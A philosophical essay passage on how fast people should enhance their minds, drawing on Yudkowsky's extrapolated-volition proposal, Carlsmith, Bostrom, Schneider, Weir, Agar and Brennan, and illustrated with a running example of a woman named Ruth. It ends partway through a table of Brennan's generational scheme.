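One reader asked why humanity shouldn't improve itself instead of accepting an alien gift that fixed its problems. Yudkowsky answered that the best arrangement he could imagine would be temporary and would give humanity "a breathing space to grow up". He pictured the AI's help as emergency first aid that would leave people to do their own work and decide their own future. He even thought the AI should not argue with people or show them its reasoning. If people got used to asking their extrapolated volition for answers, the AI might extrapolate them and find that they knew no other way to get answers.

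He expected direct voting to take over as people matured. Early on, the AI might overrule a decision that someone would predictably regret. As people became wiser and better informed, their decisions would come closer to their volitions, until their votes could settle matters directly, without anyone having to set a date for the change. A limit on enhancement could loosen similarly as people became better at judging their own alterations. But agreement between decisions and volitions isn't always a sign of maturity. If an alteration removed every attachment that pulled Ruth in a different direction, she would be less conflicted, but she would also have lost much of what she wanted to keep.

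Yudkowsky came closest to a rule about development when he discussed infants. An AI that extrapolated a six-month-old's mind in isolation might turn the child into a strange "super-infant", because nothing in the infant's own psychology would lead it to become a human adult. He suggested that humankind might define a range of acceptable starting minds and require all others to grow into it. A six-year-old, for example, might have to grow to eighteen before choosing a direction. Whether an adult could choose to become six again seemed to him a separate question.

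This would require a certain maturity, however long it took to reach. Ruth already has it as an ordinary adult, but a sudden upgrade might make her a beginner again, with faculties she had never learned to use. The same reasoning could then justify making her wait before the next alteration. How long she should wait would depend on how quickly she learned to use her new mind, and some of that learning might need other people's company as well as time.

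Yudkowsky also advised humanity to "take it sloooow" after the Singularity, the arrival of intelligence greater than human. He gave this advice while explaining why he no longer thought that people should be protected from every effect they had not consented to. He thought that removing all such effects would destroy a good deal of human nature, and he had become more careful about giving up parts of his own humanity. His advice applies naturally to enhancement, but it was general, and he did not suggest that any particular pace was safe.

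### Where a speed limit would belong

Yudkowsky distinguished the AI's starting procedure, which he called the initial dynamic, from a kind of future he called a Nice Place to Live. The initial dynamic is meant to find out what kind of future people want, and a Nice Place to Live is one possible answer. In his version, people live under a few simple background rules, as they do in *Free to Optimize*. Ageing is one of our present background rules, and he would like to replace it.

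A speed limit on enhancement would be a background rule of this kind, and his reasons for leaving such rules out of the starting procedure apply to it quite well. The limit would be complicated, since someone would have to define what counts as one step. It would also be a guess about how to preserve people's values, and it would matter only if people wanted to live under such rules. If the starting procedure worked, the AI could discover the need for a limit without having one built in.

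His most important reason was that built-in rules are harder to remove than to add. For example, if people can change the rules only by compromise, they will find it almost impossible to remove that requirement. A speed limit could become entrenched in a similar way. If people had to become much wiser to see that the limit was a mistake, the limit would delay the discovery.

Two days after writing the original essay, he applied this warning to his own proposal. He decided that the rules about coherence and influence, including the preference for "stop" over "go", belonged with the Nice Place to Live. He feared these rules would make it too hard for people to move away from the programmers' first attempt. He guessed that humanity might later adopt a permanent Bill of Rights, but thought that if he wrote ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong.

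An early limit can still be defended. Yudkowsky preferred to start with humanity's collective volition because people could move from there to a system based on individual volitions, but could not move back. By the same reasoning, people who begin slowly can speed up later, while someone who has already made a large leap may not want to return. This is a fair argument for temporarily holding back large leaps while the AI works out what people want. It doesn't support a permanent limit, and even a temporary one would be bad for Ruth's brother if he needed the treatment soon.

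### Extrapolation is a rapid enhancement too

The AI would have to consider how fast people should change long before anyone voted on a speed limit. Yudkowsky described extrapolation as an idealised estimate of what would happen if the AI upgraded someone's mind. In this estimate, the AI might add new knowledge, have the person think for a year, and see what they believed after growing up for fifty years. A superintelligence might work through those fifty years in an afternoon. If the AI used this method to decide whether Ruth should change quickly, it would be relying on the judgement of a predicted Ruth who had already changed quickly.

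Predicting how enhancement would change Ruth is safer than enhancing her. If the predicted Ruth goes mad, the AI can discard the prediction, and the real Ruth is unaffected. But if rapid enhancement tends to distort what people care about, an accurate prediction will include the same distortion, and the AI may mistake the distorted values for her deeper wishes.

The AI has to learn from Ruth what wisdom is, so it can't begin by asking what she would want if she were wise. Yudkowsky's partial answer was that it can ask what she would count as wisdom if she knew more and thought faster, then put the same question to that wiser Ruth, keeping track of how far she has moved from the original. He wrote that the extrapolation must climb "from the foothills of your current self", so he too favoured going step by step, though within the prediction. The size of the steps still matters there, but how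 long they take does not. The AI also has to compare each stage with the original Ruth, because relying on each stage to approve the next has the same weakness as step-by-step consent on the slow route.

Another reader asked what would happen if the AI could predict people only by simulating them in such detail that the simulations were people too. Yudkowsky thought that cruder predictions might be enough, but admitted that they would limit accuracy and might introduce systematic bias. An AI that ignored the problem could create someone very like Ruth and put her through the overnight change it was supposed to assess.

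### Which ideal self?

In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith challenges the broader view that what is valuable for a person depends on what an idealised version of them would value. He imagines a version of himself with full information, which might require a brain the size of a galaxy. This being shows him a world of light bouncing between tiny machines, computing something that no human could understand. The being explains that it is a little like happiness, but probably not conscious. Carlsmith would rather create a world of happy puppies, and the being tells him that this would be a terrible mistake. He can't tell whether the being has seen something precious or its values have gone badly wrong.

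Yudkowsky's rules count against both the machines and the puppies. The AI should be slow to build the machines because they are at long distance, and it should listen carefully to the being's warning, "don't create the puppies". If these are the only two options, stopping one means choosing the other, so the rules don't settle the choice. Ruth's request is similar. Refusing the upgrade commits her to another day with the mind she has, and her brother to another day without treatment, even though refusing can look cautious.

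Carlsmith also doubts that there is one correct way to idealise a person. For example, a novel might contain no falsehoods yet reliably turn altruists into egoists, and it is unclear whether a person's ideal self should have read it. The order in which people learn things may also affect where they end up. Their present attitudes can't easily settle which procedure to use, because those attitudes often conflict and may be mistaken. If we ask their idealised selves to choose, we already need a procedure for idealising them. The final self's approval of how it came about doesn't help much either, because a person brainwashed into loving paperclips might approve too.

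Ruth's approval after an upgrade is therefore weak evidence that she has grown. Any judgment about her growth has to rely heavily on her approval beforehand, even though she understands less then.

Carlsmith considers two replies. Different procedures might eventually lead to the same values, although nobody has shown that they would. Or their results might overlap enough to be useful, since he doubts that any plausible ideal version of himself would want to torture cats. The second reply is more convincing and suits the AI's narrower job of preventing disasters, but Ruth could not use it to choose among many decent futures.

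He puts more trust in a milder idealisation, a ghost of himself that can travel anywhere and watch any life but is not much smarter than he is. If the ghost made copies of itself and built a civilisation, he would defer to that civilisation at first but lose confidence as it became harder to understand. He concludes that such imagined selves are advisers, and that people have to create their values partly by choosing. A slow route would give Ruth more occasions to do that than a guardian that calculated the answer and enforced it.

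### Do people's values converge?

Even if the AI knew how to idealise each person, the results might conflict. Stuart Armstrong (2014), in *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, pointed out that a Marxist, a libertarian and a fundamentalist Christian may treat their neighbours in much the same way. Their ideologies make more difference to how they vote, and more still to how they would redesign the universe. He therefore expected coherence to become harder as extrapolation went further, and suggested finding out what people agree on before extrapolating. Someone, apparently Yudkowsky, replied that the AI would mostly ask how people would respond to concrete situations they had lived through, which would remove much of the fantasy. That may settle some disagreements, but people with plenty of experience of the same situation still disagree about it.

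Yudkowsky has argued that if a superintelligence pursued values slightly different from ours with enough force, it might destroy almost everything we care about. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith (2024) asks why this wouldn't also apply between humans. He borrows a comparison from the blogger Scott Alexander to the San Francisco area's railway, where several lines share a stretch of track but end on opposite sides of the map. Similarly, two kinds of utilitarian may agree about nearly every ordinary choice, even though one ultimately wants a universe full of bliss and the other wants an empty one.

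Carlsmith then takes the argument to a conclusion he does not accept. A book, a love affair or even indigestion may slightly alter what someone cares about. If every small difference were disastrous, people could trust only themselves at this exact moment. Ruth would then have as much to fear from ordinary life, or from changing slowly over a hundred years, as from changing overnight. This is absurd partly because ordinary people can't remake the universe to suit themselves. Carlsmith suggests that much of the danger comes from any single agent having that much power, although values still matter when power is shared.

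This gives a different reason to limit the speed of enhancement. Even if Ruth kept all her values, other people might have good reason to stop her from suddenly becoming vastly more powerful than they were. A limit that kept people roughly equal in power would address that worry, but only if the guardian enforcing it could be trusted with more power than any of them had.

One reader of Carlsmith's essay on LessWrong replied that people's values can refer to one another. If Ruth wants her brother to get what he wants, among other things, then extrapolating her values further need not set her against him, provided that this concern survives. Another reader imagined people who each want only food for themselves. They have no shared goal, but they could all agree to build an AI that feeds everyone. A third doubted that anyone could reflect safely except among peers with similar power, which is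 a good argument for people developing together. A fourth thought that our moral ideas are unreliable outside familiar conditions, so we should explore beyond them slowly and carefully. This is the most direct case for a slow pace, but it depends on people learning from each step before taking the next.

Yudkowsky expected some disagreements to disappear when people corrected mistakes of fact or thought harder, but he had never promised that everyone would agree. He argued that goodwill adds up across people while hatreds tend to cancel out. He also allowed that humanity might want nothing coherent, in which case the plan should fail safely. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* includes his later clarification that "coherent" is an instruction to act only on the parts that cohere. If a person's values could settle in several places, the AI should keep satisfactory options open and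 not choose between them. For Ruth, that would mean protecting her ability to choose a slow or a faster route, so long as neither led to a disaster that people broadly agreed to prevent.

### The later version on Arbital

*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, on Arbital, where Yudkowsky set out his later views, describes three main directions of extrapolation: more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and better understanding and control of oneself. Its summary describes people who know everything the AI knows and think as fast as it does, which is an enormous enhancement. Growing up together is no longer on the list, but the page does specify which changes count as progress, such as those that come from learning facts or considering more arguments. It advises against just predicting what people will believe in a thousand years, because by then they might have accidentally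 "blissed themselves out" while modifying their brains.

The bigger change is that extrapolated volition, which in 2004 was meant to guide the AI that gave humanity its breathing space, is on Arbital a possible goal for a second AI. The first should remove the immediate danger through a more limited task, because extrapolating humanity's wishes is too difficult for a first attempt.

The page also discusses whether anyone should inspect the result before the AI acts on it. A check might catch a disastrous error, but people would also be tempted to overrule conclusions they merely disliked. Ancient Greeks, for example, might have rejected a future because it contained too few glorious deaths in battle. One proposed compromise would let a single person look and answer only yes or no. Anyone who checked a prediction of Ruth's future would face the same problem, because growth and value drift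 can both look shocking from the viewpoint of Ruth at forty.

In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted Thomas Cederborg's criticism of a method for bargaining between people's volitions that starts from what would happen if a randomly chosen person became dictator. Under this method, if 1% of people sincerely wanted to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell was a hundred times as bad as a heaven would be good, they could demand control of the whole future in return for not creating it. Yudkowsky added that humans at their present intelligence probably shouldn't try to implement extrapolated volition at all, even after deliberating for a long time. If he is right, some people may have to become more intelligent before anyone can safely use extrapolated volition, and they will have to decide how fast to enhance themselves without its help.

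## Bostrom's seven conditions for becoming posthuman and staying oneself

Without an AI to predict what they would want, people who must decide how fast to enhance themselves need another way to judge a proposed change. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) listed conditions under which someone who changed enormously would most plausibly remain the same person. He defines a posthuman as someone with at least one general capacity far beyond what any present human could reach without new technology. He considers three capacities, which are health, thinking (including the appreciation of music and humour) and emotion, and leaves aside cost, medical risk and the effects on society.

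Bostrom argues first that being posthuman could be very good. People already spend heavily on health and education, and those with a gift for music seem at least as keen as others to become more musical. He thinks people who have a capacity generally judge its value better than people who lack it. For example, many able-bodied people believe they would rather die than live as paraplegics, but most people who become paraplegic find their lives worth living. He also compares us to a tribe that has never left its narrow valley, and argues that the range of lives open to posthumans is so much larger than ours that it would be surprising if ours already included all the best ones.

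But when a change affects values, experienced judges are no more reliable than Ruth would be after her upgrade. In *How Philosophy of Mind Can Shape the Future*, the philosophers Schneider and Mandik (2018) imagine enhanced people in 2250 who beg everyone else to join them. The enhanced claim to have solved the great philosophical problems, but their solutions sound like gibberish to the unenhanced, who can't tell whether the enhanced understand more or have badly engineered minds. Bostrom grants that better information or reasoning could overturn his argument.

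Even if Bostrom is right that being posthuman is good, becoming posthuman might not be good for Ruth. Suppose the composer Joseph Haydn had a better life than an ordinary man called Joe Bloggs, even by Bloggs's own standards. To become Haydn, Bloggs would have to lose his memories, goals, skills and whole personality. The person who then had Haydn's life might not be Bloggs. Bostrom doubts that Bloggs would survive even if the change were gradual. He thinks becoming posthuman can be different because a person could keep much of what Bloggs would lose.

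### Which conditions depend on speed?

Some overnight changes seem harmless to Bostrom. He might worry that a procedure to permanently stop his body from ageing while he slept would fail, but he wouldn't worry that its success would replace him with someone else. He compares this to a prisoner who expects to die tomorrow and then receives a pardon. The prisoner's life expectancy rises from one day to forty years, but he is still the same man.

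It is less clear whether people would remain themselves after radical changes to their thinking and emotions. Bostrom suggests that the case for preserved identity is strongest when seven conditions hold. The table lists them, with an assessment of whether an overnight change could also meet each one.

| Bostrom's condition | Could an overnight change meet it? |
|---|---|
| (a) The change adds or improves capacities without sacrificing old ones | Yes, with a good enough design |
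| (b) The change happens gradually over an extended period | No |
| (c) The person freely and competently chooses each step | Only if they understand the whole change beforehand |
| (d) The person can still exercise their old capacities from time to time | Yes |
| (e) The person keeps their old memories and many of their basic desires and dispositions | Yes, if the designer knows how to preserve them |
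| (f) The person keeps many of their relationships and social connections | Possibly, though it also depends on other people |
| (g) The change fits the person's life story and idea of themselves | Sometimes, as a sudden religious conversion can |

Bostrom gives no separate argument for gradualness. If Ruth met the other six conditions, it is hard to say what she would lose by changing overnight. Gradualness seems to matter mainly because it makes some of the other conditions easier to meet. For example, it gives Ruth's friends time to get used to her, and Ruth time to work out how the change fits into her life.

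Bostrom's picture of becoming posthuman suggests that a gradual start may protect little. In the early stages, while their abilities are still within the human range, the person stops spending weekends in the pub talking about football with their old friends. They find new friends who want to discuss more important things, and together they campaign for political prisoners. Bostrom says that this person's life has improved "by any reasonable criteria". He may be right, but the old friends have still lost someone, even though the change was gradual.

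Ruth could also meet all seven conditions and still lose what she values most, because she has to keep only "many" of her basic desires and relationships. Over a century of freely chosen steps, she might stop caring about her brother while keeping her memories, her pupils, the quartet and her love of chemistry. The change might even make a good story, about a woman who spent half her life looking after someone else and finally began to live for herself.

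Bostrom adds that a change could preserve enough of a person's identity without meeting every condition. He also says we shouldn't judge technological changes more strictly than emigration, a new career or a religious conversion, all of which people are free to undertake suddenly. By that standard, a guardian would need some reason besides identity to slow Ruth down, such as the danger of an untested alteration.

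### Glannon's two hundred years

A slow enough change may also threaten identity because it takes so long. Glannon (2002), in *Identity, Prudential Concern, and Extended Lives*, argued that a life much longer than the present norm would be undesirable because it would severely weaken the psychological links between a person's past and future, and with them the person's grounds for caring about their future self. Harris (2002), in *A Response to Walter Glannon*, summarised the worry: our biological lives might grow longer without our psychological lives doing the same. Bostrom reports the argument as claiming that the links could not hold for more than about 200 years.

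Ruth would be 140 at the end of her slow route, which is within the limit. But if a guardian spread the same changes over three centuries to protect her identity, then on Glannon's view she would no longer exist by the time they were finished.

Bostrom replies that he can easily imagine projects that would take him hundreds of years, and that old people often remember their early adulthood well. Better memory technology would also remove the worry about forgetting. If Ruth is constantly losing memories, a speed limit that delays improving her memory would make her lose more of them. She might do best to improve her memory quickly and change everything else slowly, though remembering her brother would not ensure that she still loved him.

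Bostrom also objects that Glannon's argument would make it undesirable for a small child to grow up, because adults don't remember being small children and small children don't plan decades ahead. Bostrom finds it more plausible that surviving and developing can be better than dying, even if the links eventually fade. This is a good reply for life extension, where the alternative is death. It helps less with cognitive enhancement, because Ruth could stay healthy for centuries and decline to have her mind redesigned.

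### The comparison with childhood

Bostrom again uses childhood in his main argument about identity. If we define identity loosely enough for an infant and the adult they become to count as the same person, then identity should also survive becoming posthuman, provided that the change is no more profound than growing up. If we define it so strictly that becoming posthuman would disrupt it, then growing up disrupts it too, and nobody thinks growing up is a misfortune.

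This is a strong argument against the view that a great change in a mind must be bad for the person. It is much weaker as evidence that Ruth's change would be safe, because children have advantages that she would lack. Adults look after them, make decisions they can't yet make and notice when something goes wrong. Those adults also know roughly what to expect, because they and billions of others have grown up, whereas nobody has been through the stages that Ruth would go through.

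A guardian could provide some of the care, and the first people to enhance themselves could provide some of the knowledge. Most people would then have a reason to let others go first, but they might be able to change quickly once a route was well understood. Slowness isn't what makes childhood safe either, since a child in a violent home takes just as many years to grow up.

Ruth also has more to lose than an infant, who has no job, no dependants and few settled values. This difference matters to the philosopher Nicholas Agar. According to *Weak transhumanism*, he fears that radical enhancement would transform the framework a person uses to evaluate things.

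Bostrom adds that if humans normally matured into posthumans, we would see it as a misfortune when someone didn't, as we now do when a child doesn't develop adult abilities. We probably would, but that may only show that people get used to whatever is normal. If everyone lost interest in their brothers and sisters at sixty, people might pity the few who didn't, but Ruth would still have good reason not to want to lose that interest.

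### Commitments to people and projects

Bostrom recognises that a change can be bad for someone who remains the same person. Suppose Mr Bloggs is so devoted to Mrs Bloggs that he would never go against her most central wishes, one of which is that he not become posthuman. The change might be bad for him overall, even if he would understand more and live longer. Bostrom allows that a solemn promise to oneself could have the same effect.

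He regards Mr Bloggs as a special case. Most people could complete their projects better and more reliably with posthuman abilities, and could often keep their commitments to other people. Ruth might be a better chemistry teacher and might find a treatment for her brother.

However, Bostrom's reply deals almost entirely with whether a person could fulfil their commitments after the change, although he introduces the problem as one about commitments they could not or would not fulfil. Ruth worries mainly about whether she would. A greatly enhanced Ruth would surely be able to look after her brother, but she might not want to. One clear advantage of going slowly here is that it gives the other person time. Bostrom notes that Mrs Bloggs might change her mind, and a husband who waited could find out whether she had.

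Bostrom's discussion of sleep comes closer to the worry about values. Humans have a reason to sleep only as long as they need to, so it gives them no reason to avoid becoming posthumans who don't need sleep. But he accepts that some people also have unconditional interests, which give them reason not to change in ways that would make those interests disappear. Ruth's love for her brother is surely more like this than like her need for sleep. If so, she has a reason to reject any change that would end that love, whether the change took one night or a hundred years.

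### Would the enhanced person still be Ruth?

In *Future Minds*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2008) is less confident than Bostrom that people would survive radical enhancement. She worries that it could remove a person's essential properties, the features they can't lose without ceasing to exist. If an enhancement removed one of Ruth's, the person with the sharper mind would be somebody else. Schneider compares knowingly choosing such an enhancement to suicide.

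Many supporters of radical enhancement hold that a person is a pattern of memories and other psychological features. Schneider tests this view with an example from Thomas Reid. A general remembers capturing a flag as a young officer, and the officer remembered being flogged as a boy, but the general has forgotten the flogging. If memory makes someone the same person over time, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, so the general must be the boy. But the theory also implies that the general is not the boy, because he doesn't remember the flogging.

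Psychological continuity avoids the contradiction by accepting chains of memories, and Schneider considers a similar repair that allows for gradual change. Under it, enhancements might be safe if they altered the brain in the ways it changes naturally. But it is unclear whether this would permit a memory chip for a law student or a new sense such as echolocation. Even if echolocation were added bit by bit over thirty years, it would not be much like anything a human brain does naturally, so the repair limits the kind of change as well as its speed.

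Schneider also disagrees with Chalmers about replacing a brain 1% at a time. She thinks the person clearly survives the first replacement but the final product is a replica. Since no single percentage could plausibly make the difference, she concludes that something is wrong with the idea that people are patterns. One could also conclude that survival has no sharp boundary. Either way, longer gaps between replacements would not help, because the difficulty comes from the total amount replaced.

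Schneider's later example, in Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), comes from a novel in which a dying man, Jake Sullivan, has his mind copied into an android. He climbs out of the scanner and finds that he is still the one dying. Schneider infers that having the same pattern isn't enough, and that a person might also need to follow a continuous path through space and time. Ruth meets this requirement on both routes, since she stays in her own bed throughout the overnight change. The requirement distinguishes altering someone from copying them, but not slow alterations from fast ones.

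In *Could You Merge With AI?*, Turner and Schneider (2020) imagine a product called Merge, which augments all of a customer's mental functions and moves them to remote computers over five years. If a person is essentially their brain, the customer dies during those five years, once too little of the brain remains. Turner and Schneider advise people to add to healthy brain tissue without replacing it. They also want regulators to require that customers learn about the dispute over identity, much as patients see a counsellor before genetic testing. This requirement would justify delaying the first alteration, but not spreading small alterations over a century.

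Turner and Schneider also complicate Bostrom's condition about life stories. On one theory of identity, people partly shape who they are by interpreting their own lives. Turner and Schneider note that devices which record a person's experiences may begin to arrange them into a story as well. An implant could give Ruth a convincing account of why she no longer visits her brother before she had thought about it. To give the condition any force, we would have to require that she work out the story herself, which takes time.

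Weir's personal identity dilemma challenges the whole project of surviving as a posthuman. Suppose surgeons replace half of Ruth's brain with powerful circuits. Most people feel that the woman who wakes up must either be Ruth or not be Ruth. On this intuitive view, identity is an all-or-nothing fact beyond her physical and psychological features, and it may require something like a soul. On the revisionary view, which Parfit held, identity consists only of physical and psychological continuities. If these hold to a moderate degree, whether we call the woman Ruth is partly arbitrary.

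Weir argues that supporters of radical enhancement need both views, although the two can't both be true. They want to live on as posthumans, and Parfit argued that our own survival matters in that way only on the intuitive view. But they expect to survive because their psychological patterns will continue, which assumes the revisionary view.

One reply is that if identity turns out to be continuity, we should value continuity as much as we valued identity. Weir answers that someone who treasures amethyst because they think it magically prevents drunkenness may reasonably value it less when they learn that it is ordinary violet quartz. Similarly, people who learn that survival is only a matter of continuity may care less about it.

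Gradual change doesn't solve this problem. It can preserve continuity, but Weir asks why continuity should matter so much. On the intuitive view, small steps don't guarantee survival either. Weir thinks he could survive having 1% of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, but not 90%. Supporters of gradual replacement would answer that their circuits, unlike Lego, do the same work as neurons, and Weir replies that this assumes what they need to prove. He also doubts that a superintelligent AI could settle the question, since on the intuitive view no amount of physical and psychological information determines who someone is. If he is right, a guardian could never verify that its speed limit had kept Ruth alive.

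Weir's argument is about replacing the nervous system or uploading the mind, and he leaves open how far it applies to milder enhancements of a biological brain. The argument also has little effect on Ruth's values. Even if she decided that her own survival mattered less than she had thought, she could still want her brother to have someone who loved him. She would then care more about whether the woman visiting him kept coming than about whether that woman was really Ruth.

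## Agar's case against radical enhancement, and Brennan's route by small steps

An enhanced Ruth will keep visiting her brother only if she still thinks the visits are worth making. In *Truly Human Enhancement*, Agar (2013) argued that radical enhancement threatens such judgements because it transforms the standards by which people judge their lives. He supports moderate enhancement, which raises important abilities to levels within or close to the present human range, and rejects radical enhancement, which takes them far beyond it. Blackford recounts in *Destiny and Desire* (2021) that Agar, in his earlier book *Humanity's End*, marked the edge of this range with Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's sprinting and the 122 years that Jeanne Calment lived. Agar also has moral objections to radical enhancement, but his main argument is prudential, meaning it concerns what is good for the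 person who changes.

### Pod people and present standards

Agar calls a change transformative if it alters someone's mind or body in a way that warrants a significant change in how they value their experiences, beliefs and achievements. His example is *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens turn humans into "pod people" who have no emotions and want above all to convert everyone else. The pod people are satisfied, and glad to be rid of their feelings. Agar thinks it would be a mistake for a human to join them, even one who knew they would be glad afterwards, though he doesn't think the pod people's existence is objectively worse than ours. McBain (2014), in *Review of "Truly Human Enhancement"*, notes that such changes also have what Agar calls rational irreversibility. Once the change is complete, the person may no longer be able to see that it was an error.

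In *Transformative change in Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, Agar (2018) drew from the film the rule that people considering a transformative change should prioritize their current attitudes over those they expect to have afterwards. If Ruth would hate to lose interest in her brother, the contentment of a later Ruth who has lost it counts for little.

Agar presents the threatened values as human ones, which other species might reasonably not share. Davies, in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, thinks the argument is better without this claim and should rest on how important a value is to the person who holds it. A young radical, for example, may have good reason to avoid becoming a ruthless capitalist like her father, even though ruthless capitalists are human too. Davies's version suits Ruth, who is afraid of losing her brother and her quartet and is not particularly attached to the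 typical values of her species.

Blackford agrees that people have to choose by their present values, but points out that those values usually include some openness to change. People train as doctors, have children or set out to understand classical music, knowing they will come to care about different things. A medical student can at least watch doctors at work, but Ruth has no such role models. Blackford therefore compares a choice like hers to a highly risky, open-ended adventure. He thinks her present standards don't automatically rule out acquiring new ones, but she needs some idea of what the new ones would be.

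### Achievements seen from the inside

Agar also argues that very large improvements can make an activity less valuable. He distinguishes external goods, such as the prize money from a chess tournament, from internal goods, which people can get only by taking part. Greater skill may keep bringing more external goods, but the internal goods increase up to a point and then decline, because we lose what he calls veridical engagement, the ability to imagine fairly accurately what it is like to achieve something.

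John Danaher, who wrote the IEET essay about the bike ride, described Agar's examples in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Veridical Engagement and Radical Enhancement* (2014). Haile Gebrselassie ran the 2008 Berlin marathon in 2 hours, 3 minutes and 59 seconds, and people could care whether someone would soon run one in under two hours. If tiny machines replaced the haemoglobin in runners' blood and let them sprint for fifteen minutes or more, an ordinary marathon would no longer test them. They might race over 262 miles instead, and Agar expects us to care less about the result. The computer Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second when it beat Garry Kasparov at chess. An amateur can read Kasparov's notes and follow his thinking, but nobody can imagine playing as Deep Blue did. Agar explains the difference with simulation theory, which holds that we understand other people by running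 through something like their mental processes ourselves. This works only if our minds are similar enough to theirs.

Danaher had two doubts. He found the superhuman marathon easy to imagine, since he could imagine sprinting and running for a long time and only had to combine the two. And even where Agar is right about what excites us, this seems to be a fact about human psychology, which doesn't by itself tell us what we ought to value.

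The second doubt is more serious. People who can't imagine an achievement may simply be missing something. Agar allows for this when he accepts that enhanced people might find their new abilities thrilling. His argument is stronger when it concerns a good that someone already has. Ruth enjoys the quartet partly because the four of them get through a difficult passage that they couldn't play last week. If she could play anything perfectly at sight, she would lose that pleasure, however slowly she had improved.

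### A past that no longer seems worth remembering

Agar's argument about identity rests on autobiographical memory. According to the theories he relies on, the brain stores outlines of the past and fills them in with the person's current knowledge, skills and concerns. Ronald Reagan reportedly forgot, late in life, that he had been president. Agar suggests that he may have kept some traces of the events but lost the background knowledge he needed to reconstruct the memories. An enhanced person, by contrast, could recover any part of their past but might find most of it too trivial to bother with. In Iain M. Banks's novel *Matter*, Anaplian leaves a society with roughly sixteenth-century technology, acquires extraordinary powers and cares less and less about who she used to be. Her society was backward and patriarchal, so she had other reasons to lose interest in it, but Agar thinks radical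 enhancement would tend to have this effect anyway.

Danaher compares deciding to enhance with deciding to start smoking, which he treats as a game against one's future self. A non-smoker who values their health knows that the smoker they might become will want cigarettes more. They can refuse the first cigarette, or limit the options their future self will have. Ruth could likewise refuse to enhance, or arrange her brother's care beforehand so that it didn't depend on her wanting to provide it. Arranging his care would protect him, but it wouldn't keep her fond of him.

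Davies reports that Agar described two ways enhancement could end a couple's relationship. If only one partner enhanced, the interests they shared might become too simple for that partner to enjoy. If both did, they might develop different interests. Davies finds this too pessimistic. A music lover who outgrew Bach would probably still love music of some kind, and people of very different abilities can enjoy food, travel and conversation together. Some couples' relationships keep their value even when one partner has progressive dementia. Davies concludes that the danger to relationships is a reason against radical enhancement, but that large enough benefits could outweigh it. Ruth has some extra reason for hope, since she already loves someone who can't manage on his own.

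### Agar on growing up a second time

Bostrom's comparison with childhood challenges Agar, because children also lose many of their interests and hardly anyone regrets it. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Radical Enhancement and Perpetual Childhood* (2014) sets out his answer. Agar defines adulthood as the stage at which someone has the physical, mental and emotional resources to make final plans for their life. Childhood prepares for it, so a child's plans are subject to the judgment of the adult the child will become, and parents stop children from committing themselves too early. If Ruth intended to enhance herself radically, she would enter a second childhood. Her plans would be subject to the judgment of a later self whose values she couldn't know, and she would have no posthuman parents to guide her. If each new self then wanted to go further, she would never reach adulthood.

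On this argument, the slow route is worse than the overnight one, because a hundred years of alterations would keep Ruth's plans provisional the whole time rather than just until the morning. Davies suggests that she could avoid an endless childhood by deciding to stop. He imagines an infinitely long beach that gets slightly better the further you walk. Someone who always went on would never enjoy it, but most people would eventually put their towels down, knowing that the spot was somewhat arbitrary. For Ruth, stopping would mean going long periods without alterations or giving them up for good.

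Danaher objected that Agar comes close to assuming his conclusion, since his definition makes adulthood the stage after which nobody needs to revise their values. He also doubted that any one stage of a life has authority over the others. And he thought the shortage of guides would end soon after the first people enhanced themselves.

In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, Agar (2014) replied that authority comes from rational capacities. Parents shouldn't let eight-year-olds marry or join the army, even if the children argue well for it, because their adult selves will be better informed and might reject the choice. Most children also want to grow up. But an adult who doesn't expect to be radically enhanced can reject an imagined superior mind's verdict on their love for a spouse or for Jane Austen's novels.

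This is a good defence of people who want to stay as they are. It is weaker if Ruth wants to enhance herself, as a child wants to grow up. Agar accepts that for adults who expect radical enhancement, whether their present choices are good depends on what their future selves will know. It is also hard to see why, if authority comes from rational capacities, far greater capacities wouldn't bring more authority.

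Danaher's other challenge was that radical enhancement might be the only way to avoid dying. Agar agreed that people can reasonably risk death to escape a greater risk of it, as when someone jumps from a car heading for a cliff. But he said they could still prefer to survive as moderately enhanced versions of themselves.

### Speed or destination?

Danaher asked Agar why the change couldn't be gradual, with each stage strongly linked to the one before. Agar granted that an abrupt change is more frightening, but he objects to the end state, however gradually people reach it. He gave the example of dementia, which someone who doesn't want it has reason to prevent even if it comes on slowly.

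However, Davies notes that in 2010 Agar wrote with some approval of moving more gradually towards the goals of radical enhancement, provided that people could still relate to their former selves, their children and their fellow citizens. An anonymous reviewer of Davies's paper went further and suggested that these losses are bad because they are sudden. When two lovers drift apart over several years, we don't regret it as we would if one of them lost interest overnight.

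Davies answered with the example of a young couple, deeply in love, who go into politics. They gradually grow apart, until they stay married only because it looks good to voters, and they come to see their early love as naive. Yet if they could have foreseen this at the start, they would have had strong reasons to resist it. Davies concludes that a series of moderate changes can add up to a radical change worth resisting, even if no single step is regrettable. This seems right, and it also makes sense of Agar's remark from 2010. He accepts gradual change while people can still relate to what they used to care about, and going slowly doesn't ensure that they can. Davies points out that gradual change does give partners a chance to influence each other's development, but his politicians had that chance too and still grew apart.

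### Brennan's generations

Cian Brennan's *Weak transhumanism* (2023) proposes a route to radical enhancement meant to avoid the losses Agar describes. Brennan finds Agar's arguments compelling, but observes that they assume an adult who starts out unenhanced. Suppose instead that a whole society enhances itself moderately and waits until the new abilities have become normal. Each later generation can then do the same. Eventually a step that is moderate for the people who take it will be radical by today's standards. Blackford had recommended a similar path two years earlier, with regular pauses to take stock and decide whether to continue.

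Brennan adds three conditions, which he calls caveats:

1. Any new enhancement, or set of enhancements, should have only moderate effects compared with the recipient's own baseline.
2. The baseline should come from measurements taken at the age of two or later.
3. Some enhancements must take place before birth or in early childhood, so that nobody experiences a radical change from their baseline.

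As an invented example, suppose an unenhanced adult scores 100 on some measure of ability and a 20% gain counts as moderate. The first generation goes from 100 to 120 in adulthood. Their children receive the same improvement before birth, so at age two they are already on course for 120, and as adults they can reach 144 with another 20% gain.

| Generation | Adult level expected at age two | Level after enhancement as an adult | Gain in one life | Gain over an unenhanced adult |
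|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 120 | 20% | 20% |
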